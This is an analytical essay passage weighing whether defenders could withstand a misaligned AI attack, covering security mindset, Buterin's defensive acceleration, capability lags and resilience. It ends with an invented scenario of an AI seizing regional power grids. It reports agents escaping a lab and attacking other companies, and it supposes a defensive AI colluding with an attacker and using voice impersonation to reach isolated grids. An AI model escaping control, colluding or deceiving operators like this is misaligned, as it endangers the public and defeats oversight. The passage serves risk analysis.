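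Computer security supports the claim that first attempts usually fail. Attackers got past the first protections built into DDR4 memory and many of the early repairs for Spectre, and engineers made better ones after somebody showed them the failures. Yudkowsky draws on the field in his dialogues on the security mindset to warn that builders who feel safe usually just haven't met a good attacker. The field has also prepared for an attack before suffering it. NIST began replacing existing public-key cryptography when no quantum computer could break it, because theory showed exactly what such a machine could do. Even so, SIKE, one of the candidate replacements, was broken on an ordinary computer. Nobody has an equally precise description of what a superhuman inventor could do.

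The comparison gives much less support to the claim that the first failure would be final. In the six cases, the owner usually lost some secrets, money or time when an attack succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to get from a break-in to extinction, about what the attacker could do next and whether anything could stop it. One of the questions in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) is whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the attacker would be far more capable than people and that people would have no comparable AI on their side.

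Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study how AI affects society, expect survivable failures to come before any catastrophic ones. They see support for this in the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). The agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

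Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) are more pessimistic about the same events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. By their account, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies in July. OpenAI partly admitted what had happened only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse. The incident gave developers a failure they could study, as Kapoor and Narayanan say. But about two months passed between the first escapes and the first public account, and a more capable agent might have made better use of that time. Developers also learn little about catching agents that hide well by studying ones that hide badly.

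A longer period with moderately capable AI would help defenders more. A commenter on *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argued that if AIs roughly as good as people exist for several years before far better ones, the world will be crucially different when the better ones arrive. Defenders would have had years to use the earlier AIs to rewrite software, monitor other models and build physical defenses, though they would still have no experience with the stronger AIs when they first encountered them.

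### Defensive acceleration

Buterin wants to use that period for *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that help people withstand attacks, instead of simply slowing AI down or racing to build it. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists examples ranging from fortifications and satellite internet to vaccines. Buterin also favors slowing superintelligent AI, because it gives defenders more time.

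He mainly objects that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

He gives a rough calculation for biological attacks. Cleaner air might cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, fast tests that let infected people know to stay home by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each person with measles would otherwise infect about 15 others, that number would fall to 0.83, and the outbreak would die out.

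The calculation multiplies the layers' effects as if the layers were independent. If an attacker designs a virus that the tests miss, the factor drops to 6, each patient infects 2.5 others, and the disease spreads. Buterin doesn't expect people to win outright, but he argues that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computers than most security experts. Attackers will find many flaws if only they have a superhuman bug finder, but developers who have one too can find the flaws before releasing the software. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write code without such flaws, they would be much less powerful than described in the scenario.

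Joshua Saxe disagrees in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026), arguing that programs and their specifications never fully express what people want. Buterin had conceded this but thought it mattered little for questions as simple as whether an attacker can take full control of a vital machine. Saxe's stronger objection is that modern programs belong to systems spread across organizations that don't share their code, so nobody can verify the whole system without making dangerous simplifications. Power, payments and hospital supplies depend on such systems.

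CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that defenders might gain more from AI than attackers do, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". Defenders own the networks, so they can slow an intruder down, and AI could do many of the tasks that now overwhelm them. The advantage depends on the AI being reliable and on defenders keeping up with newly discovered flaws.

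### How far behind can the defender be?

Buterin's argument depends on the defenders' AI being only slightly behind the attacker's. He writes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. In 2026, at least, some gaps were small. According to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, although a flaw is easier to find once somebody has described it.

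How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, an AI that is *L* months behind is weaker by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). A six-month lag means a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. As Buterin told 80,000 Hours, steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower the same, but if growth speeds up, the ratio increases. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden leap and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else.

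Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need an AI that was actually on people's side. He expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, because an AI takeover would involve broad physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

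Their disagreement depends partly on the kind of attack. A slower defender has time to notice and respond to an AI that needs factories and robots, but not to one that steals passwords or breaks a cipher. Having many competing AIs is only a limited safeguard, because several misaligned AIs might cooperate. Lukas Finnveden thought they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might side with people instead, in exchange for most of the future's resources. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal.

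### Resilience when everyone is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new AI methods take decades to spread through fields where mistakes are dangerous, partly because tools often do worse in practice than in tests. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They recommended resilience as their general approach to catastrophic risk. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also thought that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal.

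In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They want a broad range of defenses and call resilience the most neglected. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they assume that attackers and defenders will have similar tools. Resilience is more promising under that assumption than against a single AI far ahead of the rest.

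Slow organizations both help and hurt defenders. An attacker who needs a company to buy new machines has to wait for that company, but a defender who needs a thousand hospitals to install air filters has to wait for all of them. An attack on existing software avoids this delay. The warning from Pendleton and colleagues about rapid adoption of AI in infrastructure also suggests that dangerous fields no longer take decades to start using it.

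Governments have known about many of these weaknesses for years and done little. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Knight Institute, proposes ways to improve resilience without extraordinary measures and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about AI in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He had asked people who hope continuous progress will keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis caused by AI.

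Kapoor and Narayanan have since admitted that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They recommend identifying specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and investing in defenses against each. Such a defense helps against an attack nobody has described only if it works on something the attack still depends on. An air filter, for example, works on anything carried through the air.

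### One attack, with and without warning

Imagine a country with 100 regional power grids. An AI discovers how to take over the computers that control them, using a kind of flaw that no engineer has described. It starts with one grid and doubles the number it controls every ten minutes. It can reach 80 over the internet. The other 20 have local controls with no outside connection. All these numbers are invented.

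In a society with no warning and no comparable AI, the attacker controls all 80 connected grids after 70 minutes. Maersk needed at least two hours to disconnect its own network, so monitoring comes too late. Nobody can write a patch because nobody understands the flaw. The 20 separate grids keep running because somebody isolated them years earlier.

Offline backups let crews rebuild a grid in five days, but once they reconnect it, the attacker takes it back within an hour. If this cycle repeats, the grid runs less than 1 percent of the time. Crews do better if they leave the rebuilt grid disconnected and run it by hand, though this takes more workers and causes more outages.

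Suppose another society has a day's warning and an AI about as capable as the attacker's. The warning doesn't reveal the method; a laboratory might report only that a model has escaped and is studying power companies. Crews spend the day disconnecting 50 of the 80 exposed grids, so the attack hits only 30. The defenders' AI examines the damaged controllers and finds the flaw in two days. Crews install a repair as they rebuild, and all the grids are running again in about a week.

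The table also shows what each advantage is worth alone, if human engineers would need months to find the flaw.

| What the society has | Grids running after the attack | When the others can safely reconnect |
|---|---|---|
| A day's warning and a comparable AI | 70 | About a week |
| A day's warning only | 70 | Months |
| A comparable AI only | 20 | About a week |
| Neither | 20 | Months, if the attacker lets the engineers work |

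The warning saves 50 grids, and the AI saves months of repair. But officials have to act on the warning, and disconnecting grids is expensive. If nine out of ten warnings are false, they pay for ten disconnections for every real attack. The separate grids, the backups and the workers who can operate equipment by hand are useful even without a warning or an AI, but somebody has to pay for them before there is any sign they are needed.

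If the defenders' AI secretly works with the attacker, its repair could let the attacker into the 70 grids that survived, in which case the society would have done better with the warning alone. The 20 separate grids are also vulnerable because people run them. An attacker could imitate a minister's voice and order the operators to connect them, though a rule that such orders must be given in person would prevent this. A strongly uncontainable attacker might find a way in that no rule covers, and if it also meant to kill the people who do the repairs, the backups would be of little use.
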